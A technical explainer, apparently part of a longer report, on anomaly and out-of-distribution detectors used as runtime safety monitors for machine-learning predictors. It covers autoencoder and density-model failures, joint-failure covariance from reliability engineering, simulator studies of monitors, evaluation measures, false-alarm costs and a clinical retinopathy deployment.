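One-class methods learn a boundary around the reference data and reject anything outside it. The simplest boundary is a box defined by the lowest and highest value of each variable. A one-class support vector machine learns a more flexible boundary and can leave a chosen share of the reference data outside. A box accepts any combination of values that are individually within range, so it misses dependency anomalies and anything in an empty region between groups. A tighter boundary reduces these misses but rejects more normal inputs that differ from the reference data.

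### Autoencoders

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an input into a few numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. The anomaly score is the *reconstruction error*, usually the average squared difference between the input and the reconstruction. A network trained only on normal data should reconstruct other data badly.

An autoencoder can miss an input far outside the normal range if the input fits the pattern it learned. Suppose two sensors normally give the same reading, between 0 and 10, and an autoencoder compresses each pair of readings into one number. It reconstructs (3, 4) as (3.5, 3.5), and the mean squared error of 0.25 correctly indicates that the sensors disagree. But it can reconstruct (1000, 1000) perfectly, because those readings are also equal.

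Bouman and Heskes proved that every linear autoencoder reconstructs some inputs arbitrarily far from the training data with zero error. In experiments, they found similar behaviour in non-linear networks. Many of these use units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Far enough from the training data, moving further away no longer switches any units on or off, so the network behaves like a linear one.

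They also trained an autoencoder on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s and searched for images that it reconstructed too well. One image that resembled none of these digits had an error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. A second network, trained on 0s and 1s, reconstructed a mixture of the two digits with an error of 0.022, while real digits had errors of at least 1.61. The researchers constructed these images, so the results don't show how often such failures happen in practice. Whether the problem appeared also depended on the choice of digits, the random starting values and even the stage of training.

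This makes it hard to know whether a particular autoencoder is safe to use. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for badly placed regions of low error before relying on one, but finding none does not prove that none exist. According to *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026), the conditions under which autoencoders are reliable are still insufficiently understood. Kühne and colleagues note that if the compressed version of the input is too large, the network reconstructs abnormal inputs well, and if it is too small, the network can't reconstruct normal ones.

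### Density and generative models

A density model estimates p(x), which is high where normal data are common and low where they are rare. The detector rejects inputs with a low p(x). Some generative models, which can produce new examples resembling their training data, also estimate p(x).

Like the other families, density models detect some types of anomaly better than others. The detector in *Anomaly Detection with Variance Stabilized Density Estimation* (2023) had an AUROC of 0.987 for artificial global anomalies in a yeast dataset, but only 0.462 for clustered ones, which is worse than chance. The paper also reports that the detector may perform poorly on local and dependency anomalies.

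A more basic difficulty is that p(x) describes only the normal data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* points out that a detector needs the probability that an input is OOD. By Bayes' rule, the odds of this are:

P(OOD | x) / P(normal | x) = [p(x | OOD) / p(x)] × [P(OOD) / P(normal)]

The last factor is the same for every input, so the ranking depends on the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x). A density model gives the denominator, but the ratio could still be anything unless we also know the numerator, which describes the anomalies.

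The paper illustrates this with single-number inputs. Normal inputs follow N(0, 1), a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and outliers follow N(2, 1), the same curve centred on 2. A perfect model of the normal data gives −2 and 2 the same density, about 0.054, and therefore the same anomaly score. But the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x) equals e^(2x−2), which is about 7.4 for an input of 2 and 0.0025 for an input of −2. If outliers and normal inputs are equally common, an input of 2 is probably an outlier, while −2 is almost certainly normal. The perfect model's AUROC for separating outliers from normal inputs is 0.855.

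If an engineer moves the model's centre far to the left, the model describes the normal data very badly, but it gives larger numbers higher anomaly scores, which is the right order for these outliers. As the centre moves towards minus infinity, the AUROC approaches 0.921, the best that any detector could achieve here.

To build a detector this way, an engineer would need to know in advance which side the outliers were on, and p(x) contains no information about that. If the outliers were centred on −2 instead, the displaced model's AUROC would approach 0.079, while the accurate model's would still be 0.855.

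Density can also capture distinctions that are irrelevant to the task. In another of the paper's examples, the normal data consist of 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model that learns how common each breed is would typically rate any dog as 100 times more abnormal than any cat, which is unhelpful if the aim is to detect other animals.

The paper reports the same conflict in three experiments with images. The first used a Gaussian mixture, which describes data as a set of bell-shaped clusters. The researchers fitted one cluster per class to the activations of a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They then gradually replaced the measured shape of the clusters with a sphere. With each step, the mixture fitted normal images less well but detected novel classes better.

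The second experiment used RealNVP, a generative model that can calculate p(x) exactly. The researchers trained versions of different sizes on photographs of faces and tested whether they could detect CIFAR-10 images. The versions that fitted faces worst were poor detectors, but beyond a certain point a better fit lowered the AUROC. Earlier work attributes such failures to the models learning mainly how nearby pixels relate rather than what an image shows.

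In the third experiment, a Diffusion Transformer, an image generator trained on ImageNet, did reasonably well at detecting photographs of plants and animals from another collection but failed badly on images of textures. It often restored textures accurately after noise was added to them, although it had never trained on them. An autoencoder that reconstructs anomalies fails in much the same way.

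Density models may still work as detectors, but these results mean that a team can't choose between two of them by comparing how well they fit the normal data. It has to test both on abnormal inputs, so it again faces the problem of not knowing what future anomalies will look like.

### Connecting the detector to the prediction

None of these four families takes account of what the predictor does with an input. Kühne and colleagues do this by running the predictor twice, once on the original input and once on an autoencoder's reconstruction of it. If the two answers differ, the system refuses the input. The autoencoder and the predictor are trained separately, and the system needs no threshold on reconstruction error. Because it uses the predictor's output, it is somewhere between a separate detector and on-model detection.

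The researchers tested the design on recordings of 25 spoken words, among other data. The table compares it with a conventional autoencoder whose threshold accepts 90% of the training data. "Errors" is the share of accepted recordings that the predictor got wrong.

| Test recordings | Conventional: accepted | Conventional: errors | Joint design: accepted | Joint design: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
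| Unaltered | 55.3% | 1.9% | 91.0% | 1.5% |
| Mild noise | 41.7% | 0.8% | 91.3% | 1.1% |
| Strong noise | 0% | – | 89.3% | 1.5% |
| One channel reversed | 13.0% | 2.6% | 82.3% | 1.6% |

When the noise was strong, the conventional detector rejected every recording, including many that the predictor classified correctly. Its threshold was set from the training data and was too strict even for unaltered recordings, but Kühne and colleagues report that the detector could not match the joint design on altered recordings at any other threshold.

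On handwritten digits with strong noise, the predictor alone got 9.0% wrong. The joint system accepted 77.3% of the images and got 1.4% of those wrong. But it also refused images that the predictor alone had classified correctly, and these made up 14.8% of all the images.

The design depends on the predictor's answers to the original and its reconstruction being unlikely to agree by chance, so Kühne and colleagues recommend at least six classes. Even with ten classes, in a dataset of digits recorded as pen strokes, the system still accepted 59.8% of the inputs after one channel was reversed, and 72.6% of its answers to those were wrong. The comparison can't reveal an error when the predictor gives the same wrong answer to both versions.

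When a predictor estimates a number, the difference between its two answers can serve as an estimate of its error. For a predictor of exhaust catalyst temperature, this worked about as well on noisy data as on clean data. But when one sensor was delayed by two seconds, the average discrepancy between estimated and actual error doubled, from 0.63 to 1.26.

### Adding knowledge that the predictor lacks

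Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained a detector to recognise photographs in which an object-detection model, YOLOv8, would miss a person. They labelled a photograph unsafe if YOLOv8 missed anyone and safe otherwise. The detector compares YOLOv8's activations with features from DINO, a general-purpose vision model that learned from unlabelled images. It converts each into a list of 64 numbers and measures the angle between the two lists. Training makes the angle small for safe photographs and large for unsafe ones.

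The researchers set the new detector's threshold to refuse 5% of safe photographs. Without a detector, YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people in the test photographs. YOLOv8 found 84.5% of the people in the photographs that the new detector accepted. Three OOD methods that used only YOLOv8's activations raised the figure from 64.3% to 65.5% at most, which suggests that most of the missed people were in photographs that looked ordinary.

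DINO may explain part of the difference, since it may recognise things that YOLOv8 overlooks. But the new detector also learned from examples of YOLOv8's failures, while the three OOD methods learned only from safe photographs. A detector trained on the same failure labels but using only DINO's features reached 69.1%, so outside knowledge was not enough by itself. Zimmermann and colleagues did not report a detector trained on those labels using only YOLOv8's activations, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gain came from adding DINO and how much from learning which activations precede a failure.

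The detector was also much less effective on unfamiliar kinds of image. With the threshold unchanged, YOLOv8 found 71.4% of people in accepted photographs taken in bad weather, compared with 66.1% without a detector. Across six unfamiliar kinds of image, including cartoons, sketches and tattoos, the average share of people found rose only from 29.1% to 34.2%. On sketches, one of the simpler OOD methods did better than the detector, at 34.1% against 29.5%. Labels from past failures helped most when the new photographs resembled those the labels came from.

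## Measuring what the detector and the predictor miss together

Zimmermann and colleagues added knowledge that YOLOv8 lacks, while Hinkamp and colleagues treat a separate detector's differences from the predictor as a risk. Reliability engineers deliberately make redundant parts different. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) give the example of nuclear plants, where separate protection systems commonly measure different physical quantities, such as temperature, pressure and flow, so that one design mistake is less likely to disable them all.

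The two views conflict only if "different" means the same thing in both. Reliability engineers want parts that fail on different occasions, and they build the parts differently to achieve this. A detector can be built very differently from the predictor and still accept most of the inputs that the predictor gets wrong. The important measure is the share of those inputs that the detector accepts.

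### A count of missed errors

Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs. Of these, 9,500 are ordinary, and the predictor gets 3% of them wrong. The other 500 are unusual, and the predictor gets 60% of them wrong. The detector refuses 90% of the unusual inputs and 5% of the ordinary ones. Suppose also that within each group, the detector is equally likely to refuse inputs the predictor gets right and inputs it gets wrong.

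| | Ordinary | Unusual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor wrong, detector accepts (missed error) | 271 | 30 | 301 |
| Predictor wrong, detector refuses | 14 | 270 | 284 |
| Predictor right, detector refuses (false alarm) | 461 | 180 | 641 |
| Predictor right, detector accepts | 8,754 | 20 | 8,774 |

The predictor gets 585 inputs wrong, and the detector accepts 301 of them, or 51%. The error rate among accepted inputs is 3.3%, compared with 5.85% without a detector. This improvement is much smaller than one might expect from a detector that catches 90% of unusual inputs. The detector also rejects 641 inputs that the predictor gets right.

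Nine tenths of the missed errors are on ordinary inputs. A detector that rejected every unusual input, like the perfect detector Guérin and colleagues simulated, would still miss 271 errors.

The result also assumes that, within each group, whether the detector refuses an input is unrelated to whether the predictor gets it right. The 90% figure means that the detector accepts 50 unusual inputs, but it doesn't show how many of those the predictor gets wrong. The detector could miss anywhere from no errors in this group, if all 50 are among the 200 unusual inputs the predictor gets right, to 50 errors, if all 50 are among the 300 it gets wrong.

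Either extreme could occur, depending on the unusual inputs. If they are photographs at different levels of brightness, the detector probably accepts the least altered ones, which the predictor is most likely to get right. If they all belong to classes the predictor wasn't trained on, every input the detector accepts is a missed error.

The uncertainty is larger for ordinary inputs. The detector refuses 475 of them, which could include all 285 errors or none. With the same two detection rates, the whole system could therefore miss anywhere from 0 to 335 errors. To find the actual number, a team has to run the predictor on the same inputs and check its answers.

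### Joint failure and covariance

Reliability engineers have a formula for how often two parts fail together. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, studied systems that run several programs written for the same task. For two programs A and B, their model gives:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Here θ_A(x) is the probability that a program developed by method A fails on input x, and θ_B(x) is the same probability for method B. Their covariance across inputs is positive if inputs that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B.

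The covariance between two programs that do the same job is usually positive. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails only on hard inputs, independently missing a tenth of them. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. If their failures were independent across all inputs, both would fail on one input in a million. But both fail on a hundredth of the hard inputs, which is one input in 10,000. That is a tenth of either program's own failure rate, but a hundred times the rate obtained by multiplying the two failure rates.

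Littlewood and Miller showed that using different development methods makes joint failure less likely, and that a negative covariance is possible in theory. According to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, a pair of programs with negative covariance would be more reliable than a pair that fail independently, but this is unlikely in practice.

To apply the formula to a detector, count every accepted input as a "failure" of the detector. This sounds odd, because accepting an input is usually the right thing to do. But the system acts on a wrong answer exactly when the predictor is wrong and the detector accepts, so these are the two events to combine. In the worked example, the predictor fails on 5.85% of inputs and the detector accepts 90.75%:

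0.0585 × 0.9075 − 0.0230 = 0.0301

The result is the 301 missed errors per 10,000 inputs. The covariance is negative because the predictor's error rate rises from 3% on ordinary inputs to 60% on unusual ones, while the detector's acceptance rate falls from 95% to 10%. Ordinary inputs make up 95% of the total and unusual ones 5%, so the covariance is 0.95 × 0.05 × (0.60 − 0.03) × (0.10 − 0.95), or about −0.0230.

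A detector needs a negative covariance far more than an ordinary backup does. Two redundant programs that each rarely fail can have a very low joint failure rate even with a covariance of zero. But a useful detector accepts most inputs, so the product in the formula is nearly as large as the predictor's own error rate. If this detector refused the same number of inputs at random, the covariance would be zero and it would miss 531 errors. It actually misses 301, which is 230 fewer, because it refuses inputs on which the predictor is more likely to be wrong.

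With a positive covariance, the error rate among accepted inputs would be higher than with no detector. If all 925 refusals were of correct predictions, the covariance would be about +0.0054. The system would still make all 585 errors, but it would accept fewer inputs, so its error rate among them would rise from 5.85% to 6.4%.

Hinkamp and colleagues worry about differences between the detector and the predictor, which are harmful when they make the detector's refusals unrelated to the predictor's errors. Reliability engineers want differences that prevent a shared cause from both misleading the predictor and making the input look normal to the detector. For example, a lidar can still register an obstacle that glare hides from a camera. A team has to measure the covariance because the number of shared components and the similarity of the two models are not enough to determine it.

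### A detector that might be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a special case in which engineers don't need to know the covariance. They started from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults, so the requirement was that it fail on at most one in 1,000 demands for a shutdown. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might be possible to argue, though not with certainty, that its design has no faults.

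Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel A fails when it is needed, and p_B the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one situation in which it would fail. Then:

P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B

The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. To be cautious, Littlewood and Rushby assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does, so the system fails whenever A fails and B is imperfect. Once p_A and p_B are known, these two events are independent. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design, and knowing it doesn't help predict whether A will fail on the next demand. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied, which is not generally valid for two failure rates.

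For example, they take p_A as 1 in 1,000 and p_B as 1 in 100, which gives a bound of 1 in 100,000. They add another 1 in 100,000 for causes that could defeat both channels, such as misunderstanding what the system has to do. The total is about 2 in 100,000.

Littlewood and Rushby extend the bound to a monitor that watches a working component, which is a closer match for a detector in front of a predictor. The rate of undetected failures is at most M + F × p, where F is the component's failure rate, p is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and M covers failures of anything the two share, such as a sensor. If p is 1 in 1,000, the monitor greatly reduces undetected failures. But false alarms come only from the monitor, and if they are dangerous, the claim that it never raises one has to be much stronger. Littlewood and Rushby suggest a probability of imperfection of around one in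 a million in that case, although failure-free testing could relax this.

A learned detector rarely qualifies for this treatment, because a single failure in the final tests disproves a claim of perfection, and most learned detectors fail many times in any serious test. The detector in the worked example accepts more than half of the predictor's errors.

Another, less obvious obstacle is that a monitor can work exactly as specified and still mistake correct data for an error, because its specification uses an unreliable sign of a fault. Littlewood and Rushby illustrate this with American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, where a monitor checked a data connection for faults. It treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible and therefore as evidence of a fault. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The monitor triggered a reset, and the pilots' instrument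 displays went blank while they were trying to recover.

Littlewood and Rushby treat the match between a monitored property and the event of interest as a question of reliability, not perfection, because it varies from one occasion to the next. The same applies to an anomaly score. An engineer might prove that a program calculates the brightness of every image correctly and rejects all those above a limit. That proof would support a claim that the brightness check is perfect, but not that it detects wrong predictions perfectly.

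Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, relax the requirement. They call a channel "quasi-perfect" if its probability of failure is below some very small number ε. If p_B is now the probability that B is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes:

P(system fails) ≤ ε × (1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B

For a reactor that needs its protection system about twice a year for 50 years, they suggest an ε of about 1 in 10,000, which gives a 99% chance of no failure in that time.

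Even this is far beyond what most teams could show for a learned detector. To be 99% confident that a detector misses fewer than one error in 10,000, a team would have to see it catch about 46,000 errors in a row. The predictor in the worked example would make that many errors in about 790,000 inputs, all of which would have to be labelled. Teams that use learned detectors therefore have to measure the joint failure rate directly.

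### A better controller with a less effective monitor

The joint failure rate can change even if the detector stays the same. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) demonstrated this in a driving simulator. They saved five versions of the controller, a neural network that drove the car, at successive stages of training (C1 to C5). The safety monitor stayed the same throughout. It was a conventional program that used lidar to track obstacles and braked if a collision was imminent.

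Each controller drove through 2,400 scenarios, combining 150 trips with four traffic levels and four random seeds. It first drove without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination. The researchers then replayed the same actions with the monitor running, but let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before a recorded crash. This showed which crashes the monitor would have prevented. It also meant that the monitor could never cause a crash, for instance by braking suddenly in front of another car.

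With normal traffic, training reduced the controller's crash rate without the monitor from 0.95 per kilometre for C1 to 0.29 for C5. The share of crashes that the monitor prevented fell from 76% to 57%. The monitored car was still safer with C5 than with C1, at 0.125 crashes per kilometre compared with 0.228. But it had been safer still with C2, although C2 was a worse driver than C5:

| Traffic | C2 alone | Prevented | C2 with monitor | C5 alone | Prevented | C5 with monitor |
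|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 | 73% | 0.130 | 0.32 | 54% | 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 | 74% | 0.192 | 0.55 | 60% | 0.220 |

With twice the vehicles, C5 alone crashed 26% less often than C2 alone, but with the monitor added, C5 crashed 18% more often than C2. Averaged over the four traffic levels, the monitored car's crash rate rose from 0.154 with C2 to 0.174 with C5. An engineer who had measured the monitor's performance with C2 and assumed it would stay the same with C5 would have predicted a crash rate of 0.107, which is 39% too low.

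The same thing can happen in the worked example. Suppose retraining reduces the predictor's error rate on unusual inputs from 60% to 20%, but raises it on ordinary inputs from 3% to 4%. The predictor now makes 480 errors instead of 585, but 380 of them are on ordinary inputs, where the detector catches only one error in twenty. The system therefore misses 371 errors instead of 301. The detector would have caught most of the errors that retraining removed.

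Terrosi and colleagues present their result as proof that the effect can occur, without estimating how common it is. All five controllers were far too dangerous for a real road, and they came from a single training run. The difference between C2 and C5 in normal traffic is also very small. No later study appears to have repeated the experiment with a well-trained controller. Terrosi and colleagues also ask whether using the monitor's alarms to train the controller would make the effect stronger, but they did not test this. It plausibly could, because the controller would improve mainly in situations that the monitor already handles.

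Even if the effect is rare, testing a detector with one version of a predictor gives only weak evidence about how the detector will work with the next version. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that a team has to assess the detector and predictor together whenever the predictor changes, which adds to the maintenance work.

### Three measures for the whole system

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures for such joint tests. The paper has the same first author as *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. Each measure is an average over the test inputs:

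- **Safety Gain** is the system's safety with the detector minus its safety without it.
- **Residual Hazard** is the safety the system would have with a perfect predictor minus its safety with the actual predictor and detector.
- **Availability Cost** is how much of its task the system completes without the detector minus how much it completes with it.

Safety Gain and Residual Hazard add up to the hazard of the predictor on its own. Availability Cost must be reported with them because a detector that refuses everything can have an excellent Safety Gain.

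The simplest way to calculate the measures is to treat all errors as equally harmful and all false alarms as equally disruptive. In the worked example, the Safety Gain is then 0.028, the Residual Hazard is 0.030 and the Availability Cost is 0.064. The Residual Hazard is the same as the joint failure rate in Littlewood and Miller's formula.

Guerin and colleagues calculated these values for two detectors on CIFAR-10 images, both original and artificially brightened or darkened. Both detectors used isolation forests, one on features from the classifier and the other on features from a separately trained autoencoder.

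| Features from | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.184 | 0.140 | 0.304 |
| Classifier | 0.074 | 0.251 | 0.154 |

The autoencoder detector stopped more errors, but also refused about twice as many correct predictions. The covariance formula lets us compare each detector with random refusal at the same rate. The classifier got 32.5% of the images wrong, and the detector that used its features accepted 77.2% of all images. Random refusal would therefore leave a Residual Hazard of 0.325 × 0.772, or 0.251. The detector left the same amount, so it did no better than chance at picking out errors. The autoencoder detector left 0.140, compared with 0.166 for random refusal. These results cover only one simple detector of each kind, but they show that using the predictor's features does not guarantee a negative covariance.

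Errors are rarely equally harmful. Guerin and colleagues point out that misreading a speed limit of 30 as 20 is less serious than misreading a stop sign as a speed limit of 30. Refusing an input can also have consequences long afterward. Guerin and colleagues tested a simulated car that used an object-detection model to brake for a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars. The monitor stopped the car if the image had too little contrast or if the detected boxes changed implausibly between frames. In 53 runs, they added faults such as smoke, sun flare and missing parts of the image.

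In the frame-by-frame count, the monitor caught about three quarters of the frames with detection errors, and its Availability Cost was only 0.065. But when the researchers measured accidents and driving time instead, the monitor prevented only half of the accidents and its Availability Cost was 0.8. A single alarm ended the drive, so one false alarm near the start could eliminate nearly all of the driving time. The simulated car also stopped instantly and never restarted, which a real one would not do. Even so, the frame-by-frame figures were a poor guide to how the whole system would behave.

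False alarms can make a system less safe. In another test, a model proposed places for a drone to land in an emergency, and a monitor re-examined each candidate at higher resolution. If the monitor rejected them all, the drone opened a parachute where it was. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when measured on individual candidates, but only about a third when measured on where the drone would actually land, because rejecting a good landing place sometimes left only worse ones. On some images, the Safety Gain was negative.

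### Testing against several sources of failure

The usefulness of these measures depends on the quality of the test data. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) sets three requirements for testing methods meant to detect a classifier's errors. The test must use the actual classifier's errors instead of labels such as "outlier". It must cover varied sources of failure, including ordinary inputs, corrupted images, unfamiliar varieties of known classes and novel classes. It must also use a single score that applies to every method and accounts for any effect the method has on the classifier.

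The last requirement matters when a method changes the classifier, for example through a different training procedure, because each method is then tested on different errors. A method could raise its detection score by making the classifier produce more errors that are easy to detect. To prevent this, Jaeger and colleagues recommend scoring methods by the error rate among accepted inputs, averaged over all thresholds. This score gets worse if the classifier makes more errors or if the method is worse at finding them.

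Their own experiments show why testing on one source of failure isn't enough. They compared a detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's activations lie from those of the training classes, with a simple rule that refuses images when the classifier's highest probability is low. In tests based on CIFAR-100, which used unfamiliar varieties of known classes, the average error rate was 15.8% with the distance detector and 7.0% with the simple rule. In the CIFAR-10 tests, which used novel classes, the distance detector did better, with 21.9% compared with 23.8%. A team that tested only on novel classes would have chosen the distance detector, even though it did much worse on unfamiliar varieties.

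These proposals suggest the following procedure:

1. Fix the versions of the predictor, detector, threshold and fallback that the system will use.
2. Collect unused labelled inputs for each source of failure that the system could plausibly meet, and keep them in separate groups. Include a large group of ordinary inputs.
3. Run both models on every input, including those the detector refuses. For each group, count the same four outcomes as in the worked example.
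4. Weight the groups by how often they are likely to occur in use, and calculate the three measures.
5. Compare the Residual Hazard with what random refusal would achieve at the same acceptance rate.
6. Replace the equal costs with the actual consequences of errors and refusals. If the system acts over time, run it in a simulation with its fallback.

The weights can change the result considerably. If unusual inputs made up 1% of the worked example instead of 5%, with all other rates the same, the detector would stop 19% of the predictor's errors instead of 49%. A team that doesn't know the proportions should calculate the result for several plausible values.

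Each group also needs enough predictor errors, and even a large set of test images can contain too few if the predictor gets nearly all of them right. If the predictor makes only 20 errors in a group and the detector catches them all, the detector could still miss up to about 14% of such errors in the long run, at 95% confidence.

If someone could gain from getting a harmful input accepted, the team must also test the detector against people who know about it and try to evade it.

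## Counting the cost in computation, false alarms and upkeep

Testing the detector and the predictor together shows how many errors the detector stops. Whether the detector is worth having also depends on the delay it adds, the work its false alarms create and the effort of maintaining two models.

### Delay and computing time

Let d be the time the detector takes on one input, p the time the predictor takes, and a the fraction of inputs the detector accepts. In serial placement, the prediction for an accepted input is ready after d + p, and the fallback for a refused input begins after d. The average computing time per input is d + a × p. In parallel placement, the prediction for an accepted input is ready after the longer of d and p, and the computing time is always d + p.

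Suppose the detector takes 10 milliseconds, the predictor takes 40, and the system accepts 95% of inputs.

| Arrangement | Wait for an accepted input | Computing time per 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor alone | 40 ms | 40 s |
| Serial | 50 ms | 48 s |
| Parallel | 40 ms | 50 s |
| Parallel, stopping the predictor after a refusal | 40 ms | 48.5 s |

Serial placement makes every accepted input take 25% longer and uses only 4% less computing time than parallel placement. Running both models in parallel and stopping the predictor as soon as the detector refuses an input saves most of that computing time without the delay, but engineers can then no longer check the refusals for false alarms.

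When the two models run in parallel, the detector adds no delay only if it is faster than the predictor. With a 60-millisecond detector and a 40-millisecond predictor, processing an accepted input would take 60 milliseconds in parallel and 100 in series. Variable running times add more delay. Suppose each model independently takes either 20 or 40 milliseconds, with equal probability. Each averages 30, but the slower of the two takes 40 in three cases out of four, so the average delay is 35.

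A serial detector can also save computing time compared with having no detector. It does so when d is less than (1 − a) × p, meaning that the detector's computing time, as a share of the predictor's, is smaller than the share of inputs it refuses. The detector in the table takes 25% as long as the predictor and refuses 5% of inputs, so it uses far more time than it saves.

The condition is easier to meet when the predictor is a large language model. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for running such models, gives timings for Meta's Prompt Guard 2, two small models that screen prompts. The smaller takes 19.3 milliseconds per check and the larger takes 92.4. Suppose the main model needs two seconds per prompt on the same hardware, and the detector refuses 3% of prompts. Without a detector, 1,000 prompts take 2,000 seconds. With the smaller detector they take 1,959, because 30 prompts never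 reach the main model. With the larger one they take 2,032, because the checks add more time than the refusals save. Even the smaller detector's 2% saving is worthwhile only if most of the 30 refused prompts should have been refused.

### False alarms when anomalies are rare

Suppose a system receives 100,000 inputs a day, of which 100 are anomalies. The predictor gets every anomaly wrong and every ordinary input right. The detector rejects 95% of the anomalies and 5% of the ordinary inputs. It therefore raises 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so 98% of its alarms are false.

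If a person needs two minutes to review an alarm and earns $30 an hour, each review costs $1. Reviewing the 5,090 alarms then costs $5,090 a day, or about $54 for each anomaly caught. It takes 170 hours a day, which is full-time work for 21 people. The next table shows how this changes with the number of anomalies when the detector stays the same.

| Anomalies per 100,000 inputs | Anomalies caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false | Review cost per anomaly caught |
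|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 4,500 | 32% | $1.47 |
| 1,000 | 950 | 4,950 | 84% | $6.21 |
| 100 | 95 | 4,995 | 98% | $54 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 5,000 | 99.8% | $527 |

A test set with equal numbers of anomalies and ordinary inputs would not reveal the problem, because 95% of the alarms would be correct. With only 100 anomalies, the detector would have to catch 95 of them while refusing fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary inputs for half its alarms to be correct.

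The last few catches also cost much more than the average. Suppose a looser threshold refused 1% of ordinary inputs and caught 80 of the 100 anomalies. Tightening it to the level in the example catches 15 more but adds about 4,000 reviews, or $267 for each extra anomaly. That may be worth paying to avoid leaving a disease untreated, but not to avoid misfiling a photograph.

These calculations assume that reviewers stay attentive when about 53 alarms are false for every correct one. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, warn that people may ignore a monitor with many false warnings, or switch it off. For systems that receive a continuous stream of data, they suggest waiting for several high-risk inputs before raising a warning. Requiring three in a row would delay the warning, but if false alarms were independent, it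 would reduce a false alarm rate of 5% to about one in 8,000. The reduction would probably be smaller for video, because successive frames look alike and whatever triggers a false alarm in one is likely to trigger it in the next.

### Refused photographs in Thai clinics

In the example, a reviewer is available and a refusal costs a dollar. When Google tried its system for detecting diabetic retinopathy in Thailand, the fallback was more expensive. Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses who used the system at 11 clinics (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, 2020).

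Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (MIT Technology Review, 2020). Nurses normally photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere, which could take up to ten weeks. Google's system could in principle return a result in under ten minutes, but it was designed to reject photographs below a certain quality. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images.

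Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or couldn't easily miss work. Nurses were frustrated, especially when they thought a rejected image showed no sign of disease, and some spent time retaking or editing images to get them accepted. The system also had to upload each image, and slow connections at several clinics caused delays unrelated to the speed of either model. One nurse reported screening only ten patients in the first two hours of a day.

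The country's annual target was to screen 60% of people with diabetes, or about 2.7 million. If the system had refused a fifth of them and sent each to a specialist, it would have created 540,000 appointments a year, or 2,700 for every retinal specialist in the country. The shortage of specialists was the reason for trying the system.

Google changed the fallback during the study. According to Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, eye specialists began to review the rejected photographs alongside the patient's records, and patients were no longer referred automatically. This reduced unnecessary travel and worry without changing the detector. The reviews still took specialists' time, but reading a photograph takes much less time than an appointment.

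Some of the rejected images were probably readable. Beede notes that clinicians differ over which images they can grade, depending on their equipment and experience. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence* (Tran, Estevez and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of a deployed retinopathy system in which the software classed 36% of images as ungradable and an ophthalmologist only 16%. If both assessed the same images, the ophthalmologist could grade more than half of those the software rejected. Those rejections are not necessarily false alarms, because a predictor may fail on an image that a doctor can read.

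Rejection rates also vary widely. Tran and colleagues found that between 3% and 24% of images were ungradable in the studies they reviewed. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, tested a system on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2026) reports that 8% to 39% of images in that trial were rejected for poor quality. The predictor found 91.4% of the sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked its work. Rejecting an image that such an accurate predictor could have read is especially wasteful, because the patient may get a later and less accurate diagnosis.

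### Maintaining two models

A team that adds a separate detector has a second training set and a second version history to maintain. If some photographs are found to be corrupted, the team has to remove them from both training sets and retrain both models. If it retrains the predictor four times a year and the detector twice, at different times, it deploys six new pairs of models each year. Each pair needs its own joint test, as Terrosi and colleagues concluded from their driving simulations.

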